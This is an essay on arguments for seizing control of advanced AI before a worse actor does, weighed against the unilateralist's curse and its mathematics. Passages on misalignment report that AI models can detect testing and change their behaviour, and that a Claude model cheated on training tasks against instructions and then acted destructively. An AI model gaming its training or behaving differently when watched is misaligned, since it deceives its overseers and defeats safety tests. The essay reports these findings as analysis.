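# Preemption arguments for seizing control of advanced AI before a worse actor does

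## What the argument claims and why the unilateralist's curse bears on it

A preemption argument is the claim that one should take control of advanced AI, or a decisive lead in it, because otherwise a worse actor will. In most versions, the actor urged to do this is the United States or a group of democracies, and the worse actor is China. AI laboratories reason the same way about other laboratories, and any faction can make the argument. A faction here means any actor able to compete for control of advanced AI, whether a state, a coalition, a company or a group within one.

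In its simplest form, the argument is that if "we" don't sprint forward, "someone less responsible will". Katja Grace reported this worry in *Time* (2023) in order to criticise it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds a version of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But in the same sentence he described building too fast as reckless, and the essay argues for slower progress. So the argument does not settle how fast to build AI, or what to do with a lead.

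The argument also runs into a known problem with group decisions. When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, a harmful act becomes too likely, because the agent who most overrates it decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. A faction that seizes control of AI for everyone's good seems to be a clear example. Its defenders answer that the standard account of the curse leaves out the rival who might seize control first.

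### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but definitions differ in how much they require. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require an AGI to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. A system that meets only the first definition gives much weaker grounds for expecting anyone to dominate the world with it.

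Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or field mice. Many people expect it to follow AGI quickly through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI researchers, which then do the same.

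A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in 2014 for advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Advocates of racing rarely use it, writing instead of "robust military superiority" or a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats all these phrases as equivalent. This seems hasty because, as Mateusz also points out, the United States had far more power than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed to impose its will in any of them.

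Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so good conduct in training does not reveal which goal the system has acquired. Rendall and colleagues add that leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A faction that builds the most powerful AI to keep it from a worse actor fails in that aim if it then loses control of the system.

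### Six premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Control of advanced AI can give a decisive strategic advantage.
2. If we hold back, a rival will probably get it.
3. The rival's control would be worse than ours.
4. Our attempt would probably succeed.
5. The attempt would not itself cause a comparable disaster.
6. No agreement could stop both sides.

Advocates seldom defend these claims one at a time. Mateusz splits the case for an American AI race into four theses and finds that people usually debate only the conclusion and leave the rest as background.

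The reasoning behind premise 1 is that AGI could automate most labour, that many AGI systems working together could enormously speed up research and economic growth, and that a big enough economic and technological lead becomes a military one. If an intelligence explosion occurs, the lead need not be long. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essays did much to spread this view, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this line in setting out the doctrine.

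Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate what could be wrong with this by supposing that AI capability comes in numbered levels. The usual assumption is that, at some level, AI dominates anyone one level behind. But dominance might require level 30 against level 15, and a rival can keep a gap that wide from opening by stealing the leader's model or training its own on the leader's outputs. The CNAS report adds that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence, and that this could sometimes be unworkable. Premise 1 could still be true, but it would require a larger lead, which makes premise 4, that our attempt would succeed, harder to believe.

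Premises 2 and 6 are easy to confuse. Premise 2 is a forecast of what the rival does if we hold back, while premise 6 is the claim that nothing we offer could change the rival's course. In a post, the research group AI Impacts distinguishes two situations that people describe with the same word. In one, many people are building AI very fast; in the other, the incentives make building very fast each one's best selfish move. The first can be true without the second. AI Impacts warns that people who miss this presume the other players are immovably committed to winning, and give up on coordination without trying it. A rival may also be racing because we are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think one side's conduct influences whether the other races. If so, seeing a rival race at full speed tells us rather little about what it would do if we slowed down.

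Premise 3 has a selfish and a moral version. The selfish version requires only that the rival's dominance would be bad for one's own country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that anyone who claims a country morally ought to win must hold that its victory would be much better for the world. The unilateralist's curse directly challenges only the moral version, because the curse concerns agents who aim at the common good. Advocates move between the two versions without saying so.

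Premises 4 and 5 cover what happens if we try. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of a race: a rival overtakes you, the race sets off a war, or humans lose control of the AI. The first counts against premise 4, and the other two count against premise 5. The standard in premise 5 is comparative, so an advocate may accept considerable risk if the rival's victory would be terrible enough. That doesn't make every risk acceptable, because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, human extinction could be substantially worse than living under an adversary's dominance.

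Premise 1 is also in tension with premise 5. The more firmly everyone believes that advanced AI brings domination, the stronger the rival's reason to attack before we finish. An advocate who relies on premise 1 to show why the prize matters has to give it the same weight when estimating how the rival will react.

The argument doesn't need every premise to be near certain. Someone who gives the rival only a one-in-three chance of gaining control may still want to move first, if the rival's control would be bad enough and trying takes few resources and carries little risk. But taken together, the premises must make seizing control better than the alternatives, including an agreement.

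### Three acts the argument is used to defend

The mildest form of preemption is staying at the technical frontier, which means building AI about as capable as anyone else's. Amodei defends this while asking for a slower pace of development.

The next is using a lead to dictate terms. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) urges American policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and describes a lead as a prerequisite for democracies to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states". Under Amodei's earlier "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would also gain a clear lead in powerful AI and use it to set terms for others.

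The best-known proposal for taking control outright is the "pivotal act", in which a team with a safe AGI uses it to shut down every other AGI project by force, though perhaps without violence. The post *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argues against the idea. It attributes it to people in and around the effective altruism and rationalist communities, who argue for it "sometimes jokingly and sometimes seriously". The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* shows how preemption reasoning leads to a pivotal act. It supposes that several groups control AGIs that follow orders. Whoever attacks first probably wins, so if vicious people attack while better people hope for peace, the result is extinction or permanent dystopia. A later edit to the post says the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act.

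An argument for staying at the frontier does not by itself justify taking control. It requires only a weak form of premise 1, that falling behind is dangerous. Anthropic rejects the picture of a race with a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, which would be odd if its case rested on the full-strength version of premise 1. A company can also later reverse a decision to stay at the frontier.

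Taking control requires nearly every premise in its strongest form. The advantage must really be decisive, and the attempt must succeed against the resistance of every other party. Premise 3 also changes meaning, because it now compares our unchecked rule with the rival's rather than our lead with the rival's lead. Mateusz warns that such power would gather in a small ruling class and corrupt its values. Dictating terms is an intermediate case. Mateusz distinguishes a better bargaining position, or the ability to win a war with heavy losses, from the power to impose one's values on others without unacceptable moral harm. A faction that mistook its better bargaining position for that power could do a great deal of damage.

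Nobody can take control without first being at or near the frontier, so a rival watching from outside may be unable to tell whether an actor is trying to reach the frontier or to take control.

### Preemption and prevention

The word "preemption" comes from the ethics of war, where it means striking an enemy who is about to attack. Striking one who might become dangerous years from now is called prevention, and it is much harder to justify. By these definitions, most so-called preemption arguments about AI are arguments for prevention. Rendall and colleagues note that states have historically resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, but they also see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI, most plainly that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial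 Intelligence*, ask whether states could be tempted to go to war to secure AGI's advantages or to deny them to others. The CNAS report recommends that American policymakers use a scenario exercise to rehearse when they would intervene to keep China from building AGI.

Imminence is hard to judge in AI. An army massing at a border is a visible warning of attack, but the moment when AI becomes decisive "will likely be recognised only in hindsight", according to *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a proposal for a shared international AI programme. Rivals therefore have reason to act early, based on a forecast.

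Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, argues that preemption differs from prevention in how certain the coming wrong is, not how near. An act against a distant but certain violation of rights could then count as preemptive. This probably doesn't help the AI case, because premises 2 and 3 are predictions about what a rival will build and how the rival will use it, which few people could honestly call certain. These standards are stricter for some acts than for others. Building a data centre is not an act of war, and a company that stays at the frontier needs less proof than one that means to shut down everyone else.

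### The unilateralist's curse in words

Bostrom and colleagues imagine that the twenty most technologically advanced nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols into the air. Each nation studies the question separately, and nineteen decide against it. One estimates that the benefits exceed the drawbacks and releases the aerosols, and the average global temperature drops by almost one degree.

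Each nation in the story is unselfish and makes an honest estimate, which can err in either direction even without bias. If cooling the planet is a bad idea, most estimates will be negative, but one nation with a positive estimate is enough for it to happen. The more nations there are, the more likely it is that at least one will overestimate the benefits enough to act. Economists call the same effect at auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize.

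The curse also works in reverse. When a project needs everyone's participation, any single agent can spoil it, so the outcome depends on the most pessimistic one. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that every signatory must ratify. An agreement to hold back on AI would have the same weakness, since the faction that most underrates it could make it fail even if all the others judged it correctly. This may be part of why Premise 6 seems plausible.

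Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", which says that an actor in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, for instance by acting only if it judges that a majority of those able to act would approve. A faction with an enemy would understandably refuse, because following the principle would give a vote to the actor it fears.

Bostrom and colleagues include a case of preemption reasoning among their historical examples. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that the German threat had been smaller than it had seemed. Bostrom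 and colleagues leave open whether the disclosure was a mistake. But the error Rotblat came to see was mainly about the rival, and that kind of error cannot arise in the aerosol example, which has no rival.

That story depends on the assumption, which Bostrom and colleagues state openly, that the act has the same value whoever performs it. Aerosols would cool the planet equally whichever nation released them. Premise 3 of preemption arguments contradicts this assumption. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends largely on what its builders and the societies governing it decide to do, rather than being a fixed quantity, and that with many actors able to build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which presents a mathematical model of a race to AGI, uses the term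 "saviour premium" for the extra reason to act first that comes from believing oneself safer than one's rival. Because this premium depends on belief, it can apply to two rivals at once if each believes itself the safer.

Rivalry also changes what happens if a faction doesn't act. The climate stays as it was if all twenty nations hold back, whereas according to premise 2, if one faction doesn't seize control of AI, another will. Perhaps the curse then no longer applies, because someone will act and the only question is who. Or perhaps factions overrate their rivals' wickedness and their own good judgement instead of overrating the act, so that the most frightened or most self-assured faction goes first. Rivalry could even worsen the curse, if every faction reasons this way and each one's preparations confirm the others' fears.

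## The case for a democratic lead in AI, as its advocates make it

Four documents by three authors set out the case for a democratic lead in AI at length. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that the "free world" must reach superintelligence before China does. Four months later, Amodei proposed the entente strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. In January 2026 he wrote about AI's dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and that May his company, Anthropic, published *2028*. The table shows which of the six premises each author argues for, merely asserts or leaves out.

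| Premise | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Amodei, 2024 | Amodei, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can give a decisive advantage | argues | asserts | argues | argues for a weaker form |
| 2. A rival will get it if we hold back | argues | leaves out | asserts, with brief reasons | argues |
| 3. The rival's control would be worse | argues | asserts | argues | argues |
| 4. Our attempt would succeed | argues, if labs improve security | asserts, with doubts | argues from chip controls | argues from chip controls |
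| 5. The attempt would not cause a comparable disaster | argues only that a lead is safer than a close race | leaves out | argues about misalignment | argues only that a lead is safer than a close race |
| 6. No agreement could stop both sides | argues | leaves out | asserts | leaves out |
| Act defended | dictating terms, close to taking control | dictating terms | staying at the frontier, dictating terms | staying at the frontier, dictating terms |

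### A few years' lead as a decisive weapon

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for premise 1 is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's army was the fourth-largest in the world, roughly matched the coalition in numbers and held prepared defences, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He expects billions of AI scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead would be worth at least ten ordinary years, so a lead of two or three years would reproduce the Gulf War gap. He thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect the lagging side, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage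 its missiles.

The Gulf War was fought with weapons that both armies already had in the field. A lead in AI research becomes a lead in fielded weapons only when someone builds the drones and interceptors. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build them, though he grants that unknown frictions could slow things down.

On premise 2, he expects China to compete by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and by stealing the algorithms. He thinks that without the theft, the West's better algorithms would give the United States a "reasonably comfortable lead". So a good part of the danger he describes comes from poor security at American laboratories, which they could fix without building AI any faster.

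His case for premise 3 is more careful than his chapter title, "The Free World Must Prevail", suggests. He says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are. A dictator with an obedient robot army and police force would not have to fear a coup or a revolt, so nobody could correct the regime's mistakes. But he admits that he does not know the Chinese government's intentions, and that anyone would find such power hard to resist using. He offers little more than the hope that the ideas behind the US Constitution will keep an American government from giving in to the same temptation.

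He calls an international safety treaty "fanciful" because of premise 1. If a few months' lead is decisive, a country that secretly breaks the treaty wins everything, so each side has to assume that the other will cheat. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by secretly building some more. The argument is strong if a few months' lead is decisive, but if dominance takes a lead of years, the other side has time to notice the breach and start work again.

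Aschenbrenner wants the lead partly for safety. He argues that a country only two months ahead would have no margin for safety and would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of its rival. A country two years ahead could give up some of its lead, for example by pausing for six months at a critical point or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he proposes, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States would not interfere in its affairs, in exchange for China accepting limits on superintelligence.

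This is dictating terms, and it comes close to taking control, because American military power would ultimately back the limits. Aschenbrenner does not explain what would make the United States keep its guarantee once it could destroy a rival's forces "without taking significant casualties".

He doesn't claim that the attempt would be safe. He sees a "pretty reasonable shot" that existing methods will mostly work for AI somewhat smarter than people, but calls vastly smarter AI "a scary ballgame". He expects tremendous incentives for first strikes and a real chance that the final stage of the race takes place during a world war. But he argues that an American-led coalition with a healthy lead is probably safer than the alternatives. He also had a financial interest in the forecast. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment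 fund based on it.

### The entente strategy

In Amodei's version, a coalition of democracies would take the lead by securing the AI supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use this advantage, which Amodei says could be temporary, to build military superiority ("the stick") and to offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy for promoting democracy ("the carrot"). He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would be isolated, and eventually they would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. At best, he writes, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant.

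Amodei calls this his "current guess" and credits the outline to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) made a similar appeal that December in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, urging the United States to work with its allies for a "democratic advantage" in the most capable AI. One of those colleagues, Jason Matheny, headed RAND. When Amodei restated the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he thanked both Cuéllar and Matheny for comments. These advocates may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view separately.

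Amodei's bargain differs from Aschenbrenner's, which offers adversaries non-interference. Amodei wants democracies to set terms partly "to prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian countries", and he hopes AI services that dictators cannot block will help dissidents weaken their governments. The Chinese Communist Party could perhaps accept Aschenbrenner's deal if it trusted the offer, but it would have good reason to see Amodei's as a plan to remove it from power.

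Amodei wrote the 2024 essay to describe a good outcome, and it contains almost nothing on how the plan could end in disaster. He says only that success would be very difficult and would need "extraordinarily wise decisions". He filled much of that gap in January 2026, when he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. If one country's military controlled them and no other country had anything similar, he writes, a war would resemble one between humans and mice. He adds that an intelligence explosion might make the leader very hard to catch.

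Amodei considers stopping AI development but rejects it. He argues that the method for building powerful AI is simple and the rewards are enormous, so if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he sees no way to enforce a deal with them. He proposes instead that democracies slow these countries down by refusing to sell them chips. This would give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully while still winning comfortably.

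That proposal is in tension with premise 2. If chip controls can hold China back for years, democracies partly control how much a rival gains when they slow down. The better the controls work, the safer the lead and the weaker the reason to hurry. Amodei seems to accept this, since he wants to use the buffer for caution, but he does not say how much of it he would use or who would decide.

### Limits on what democracies may do

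By 2026 Amodei was also treating democracies as a danger. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize or entrench power, and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of non-democratic countries with large data centres. He puts AI companies fourth, which he calls "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. In a democracy, soldiers and officials can refuse an unlawful order, but he worries that this protection could disappear because AI tools need so few people to run them.

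Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He finds fully autonomous weapons and AI strategists harder to judge, because democracies may need them for defence. He asks for extreme care with both, and above all for enough "fingers on the button" that a handful of people could not run a drone army by themselves. He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses of AI, and suggests treating some of them as crimes against humanity.

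*Policy on the AI Exponential* turns some of this into legal proposals. Amodei proposes that courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps through a legal panel that could shut them off. He would ban their use inside the United States and stop the government from buying Americans' personal data for bulk analysis. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. Joining the coalition would require similar safeguards, and members would keep full authority over their own affairs.

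These limits strengthen the case for premise 3 because they narrow what "our" control would mean. But most of them protect the coalition's own citizens, and the people who would have to obey them are the ones who would hold the power. People in countries outside the coalition get much less from them. For those people, the most important limit may be the proposed taboo on certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons, which is also the vaguest.

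### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's paper is the most practical of the four documents. The company wants a lead of 12 to 24 months in the capability of the best AI models by 2028. It says the United States was "at least several months" ahead in May 2026. The company thinks the longer lead is feasible because China lacks advanced chips, and because Chinese laboratories have kept up by getting around export controls and by "distillation", training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

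In Anthropic's first scenario for 2028, the United States has closed those routes. Every leading laboratory is American, and when one of them releases a model with major new abilities, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to write the rules for AI. American AI runs much of the world economy, Chinese firms sell mostly to a small group of autocracies, and the United States has leverage over China on AI governance and trade. The advantage attracts allies and talent, so the lead keeps growing.

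In the second scenario, the United States has failed to act or has relaxed its controls. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese hackers have gained further access to critical infrastructure in most countries, and cheap Chinese data centres have spread through poorer markets. When Anthropic announced the paper, it described this as a world in which Chinese firms catch up with and even overtake America. In the scenario itself, they are still slightly behind, about where Anthropic placed them in 2026. The rival in this scenario stays close but is far from seizing control, so the stakes of premise 3 are smaller than in Aschenbrenner's version.

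To reach the first scenario, Anthropic recommends three sets of policies:

- Close the gaps in export controls, including smuggled chips, Chinese firms' use of foreign data centres, and sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.
- Punish distillation, make clear in law that it is illegal when done through fraudulent accounts, and help American laboratories share information about it.
- Promote American AI hardware and models abroad, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese ones.

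Anthropic also argues that a wide lead would make AI development safer. It says that when Chinese laboratories are level or close behind, companies in both countries have more reason to release models before taking proper precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and says these are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, but it gives no example. Aschenbrenner expects the same because he thinks a rival that knows it cannot win has no better option than to negotiate. But a rival that is far behind also has a reason to refuse any agreement that would keep it there.

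The pressure also comes from competition among American companies, which would continue even in the first scenario, where all the leading laboratories are American. Amodei had written in January that the commercial race makes it harder to attend to the danger of AI escaping control, and that legislation was the only solution. None of the recommendations in *2028* would provide it. Amodei's policy essay does propose legislation, calling for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block their release. Without such measures, American companies could use up a two-year lead over China by racing each other.

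Anthropic's account of what the lead should do raises a further difficulty. In its first scenario, the lead deters aggression, strengthens America's negotiating position and wins customers, all while growing. But a country that slows down to be cautious shrinks its lead. Aschenbrenner can plan to use up the lead this way because he expects the race to end when superintelligence arrives. Anthropic describes a contest that continues indefinitely on four fronts: the capability of models, how well countries put AI to use at home, how widely they sell it abroad, and whether they stay politically stable through the economic upheaval. A country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster. This is more believable than a single decisive moment, but it leaves no obvious point at which the leader can safely slow down.

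Anthropic's best example for its modest version of premise 1 is its model Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had a similar model for defence. That would have given China a serious advantage, though one some way short of domination.

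Anthropic sells AI models and has a large stake in the policies it recommends, which would deprive Chinese competitors of chips, stop them from copying American models and promote American products overseas. The Decoder, an AI news site, noted that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic's claims may still be right, and outsiders can check much of what *2028* says about chips. The judgement that a lead would make companies more careful is harder to check, and in making it Anthropic is partly vouching for itself.

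### Losing control before gaining the advantage

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied to the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), soon after Amodei proposed it. He distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. A coalition that scales up quickly would probably build AGI before it learned how to control it. Its example would also lead China to scale up quickly, and both sides would then cut corners.

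If Tegmark is right, the coalition loses control of its AI before it gets any military advantage. Premise 4 then fails, and premise 3 no longer matters, because no one's values determine what the AI does. He challenged companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and anticipated the excuse that they have one but must hide it from competitors. He points out that a company that loses the race is much better off if the winner's AI stays under control, so it should want its competitors to have the plan. The excuse could still be valid if the plan also revealed how to build more capable systems, but a company could at least say so publicly.

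The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers the same argument more bluntly. Its reply to the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* so that good people have the lead is "No." It argues that good intentions do not help, because an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". Current methods do not produce AI that does what its operators intend, and learning to do so would normally take a great deal of trial and error, for which superintelligence leaves no room. Physicists understood the reactor at Chernobyl, and its operators had safety manuals that they neglected, whereas AI engineers have no such manuals.

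Amodei and Aschenbrenner both accept that AI could escape human control, but they disagree about how likely it is. Amodei disputes the usual argument for expecting it, that an AI trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with all of them. He thinks this wrongly assumes that AI single-mindedly pursues one goal. Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb many humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these. In one of his examples, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, cheated on training tasks after being told not to. It then behaved destructively in other ways, as though it had decided it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating on those tasks was allowed.

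This is evidence that developers can find and fix such faults, but the method is trial and error, which, according to the website, stops working once a single failure is fatal. Amodei's own evidence partly supports that worry. When researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it believed it was not being tested, it behaved worse, so safety tests may miss the faults that matter most.

The advocates' better answer is that a long enough lead would give democracies time to make powerful AI controllable. Tegmark's objection applies most strongly to a close race, which the advocates also want to avoid. If the work takes only another year or two, a two-year lead could be enough, whereas a halt by democracies alone would leave the same work to a less careful rival. By 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on slowing China through chip controls than on "scaling quickly", the part of the entente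 strategy that Tegmark had attacked. But if control is decades away, as the website's account suggests it could be, no proposed lead is long enough. Aschenbrenner talks of a six-month pause and Anthropic of a lead of at most two years.

Tegmark wants every country, not only democracies, to allow AI that people can control and to ban the rest until its makers can show that it is safe, much as countries already do with medicines and aircraft. He notes that countries adopted those standards out of self-interest. Amodei reasons similarly about biological weapons, the one area where he sees some chance of global restraint, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". A dictatorship has just as little to gain from an AI that it cannot control. If its leaders came to believe they were building one, premise 6 would be much harder to defend.

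## The curse as a mathematical model, and what changes when it matters who acts

The advocates' case depends on estimates that nobody can check in advance, such as how likely China is to overtake the United States and how well a coalition of democracies would use its power. The mathematical model of the unilateralist's curse shows how errors in such estimates lead to action, and which parts of the problem remain when a rival might act first.

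### The chance that somebody errs

Bostrom and colleagues give an initiative a true value, V*, which is positive if the initiative would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. N agents consider the initiative without knowing V*. Each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and F(d) is the probability that an error is no larger than d.

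Suppose the initiative is harmful. An agent wrongly acts only if its error is larger than −V*, because only then does the estimate come out above zero. The probability of this is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

All N agents avoid the mistake with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single agent then acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly is about 50% among four agents, 58% among five, and 97% among the twenty nations that could each cool the planet.

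The curse also weakens as the act becomes more harmful, because honest people are less likely to misjudge it. If V* is −2, at least one of five agents acts wrongly only 11% of the time. The curse is stronger for closer calls, such as a seizure of AI that thoughtful people could see as the lesser evil.

The opposite mistake, in which nobody takes a good action, is rare. If V* is +1, all five agents hold back only about once in 10,000, because all of them must be too pessimistic at once. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) proved in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that P rises towards certainty as N grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds that maximum. Even if the agents tend to be pessimistic, P keeps rising as long as an occasional large error can make a bad act look good.

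For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent. If five governments all relied on one intelligence report, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one acted wrongly would fall towards the 16% of a single agent. But when the report was wrong, consulting one another would not help, because all five would believe it.

### Correcting for being the most optimistic

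Sensible bidders allow for the winner's curse by offering less than they think the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues recommend the same reasoning to agents who could each undertake an initiative alone. An agent's decision changes the outcome only if nobody else would act, so the agent should estimate the initiative's value assuming that everyone else in the group is less optimistic.

They calculate how cautious this should make an agent that, before forming its estimate, expects V* to follow a bell curve centred on zero, again with a standard deviation of 1. An agent on its own should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only above 1.

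With two agents, acting and holding back are equally good when an agent's estimate is exactly 0.54. The estimate is as uncertain as the agent's prior expectation of zero, so the agent should give the two equal weight and expect a true value of 0.27. It then supposes that the other agent's estimate was below 0.54, which lowers its expectation by another 0.27, to zero.

With four agents and a V* of −1, this extra caution cuts the chance of a wrongful act from about 50% to 9%. It rarely prevents a beneficial act, since somebody still acts 94% of the time if V* is +1.

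Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of theirs at Oxford, proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (2012) that if identical agents cannot communicate and all follow the best rule they could share, none of them can improve the outcome by switching to another. Well-meaning agents would therefore have no reason to depart from such a rule. The proof requires the agents to have the same preferences and to be equally likely to see any given piece of evidence.

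The online post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses this kind of reasoning to give a general reply to the curse. It argues that the alarming results apply only to agents who naively act on their own impressions. In its example, taken from Bostrom and colleagues, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, and each of them could publish the discovery.

Suppose there are five scientists, publication is as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time. One of them thinks publication would be good. If the others would publish whenever they had the same impression, her choice matters only if all four of them think publication would be bad. One favourable impression against four unfavourable ones leaves a 1 in 28 chance that publication is good, so she should not publish.

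But her colleagues can reason the same way. If they all keep quiet whatever they think, she learns nothing from their silence and has only her own impression to rely on. The solution is for each scientist to publish only some of the time. In a group of fifteen, a scientist with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15%.

With those fifteen scientists, a harmful paper comes out 99% of the time if everyone acts naively. If everyone follows the rational rule, a harmful paper comes out 43% of the time and a good paper stays unpublished 18% of the time. The post calls rational agents who act alone "still rather lousy". A majority vote would make either mistake less than 2% of the time. So careful reasoning removes much of the curse, but talking to one another removes nearly all of it.

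Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can reason like this in practice. The post cites evidence that they sometimes do. In one study, companies bidding in federal auctions corrected impressively well for the winner's curse. In an experiment with juries, individuals adjusted their votes roughly as the theory predicts, though it predicted the group's verdicts less well. But companies bid repeatedly and lose money when they overpay, which gives them practice and a reason to learn, while a faction that could seize control of advanced AI would probably get only one attempt.

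### What changes when a rival might act

A small, original example shows what happens when it matters who acts and a rival may act if we hold back. Its numbers are not anyone's estimates.

Suppose a world in which nobody seizes control of advanced AI scores 0. A world in which we seize control scores −2, since unchecked power is dangerous whoever holds it, and one in which a worse rival does scores −10. Let q be the probability that the rival seizes control if we hold back. Holding back has an expected score of −10q. If our attempt is certain to succeed, acting scores −2, which is better whenever q is above 0.2.

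This is the strongest form of the preemption argument, and its arithmetic is sound. In the original model an act worth −2 is a mistake, but here it is the right choice if the rival has more than a one in five chance of taking control.

Real attempts can fail. Suppose ours succeeds only 70% of the time, failure hands control to the rival, and the contest itself lowers the score by 1 through war damage or neglected safety work. Acting then scores 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−10) − 1 = −5.4, so it is better than waiting only if q is above 0.54. The table gives the threshold under several assumptions.

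| Chance that our attempt succeeds | What happens if it fails | Cost of the contest | Acting pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 0 | 0.20 |
| 70% | the rival is no closer to control than before | 1 | 0.34 |
| 90% | the rival takes control | 1 | 0.38 |
| 70% | the rival takes control | 1 | 0.54 |
| 50% | the rival takes control | 1 | 0.70 |

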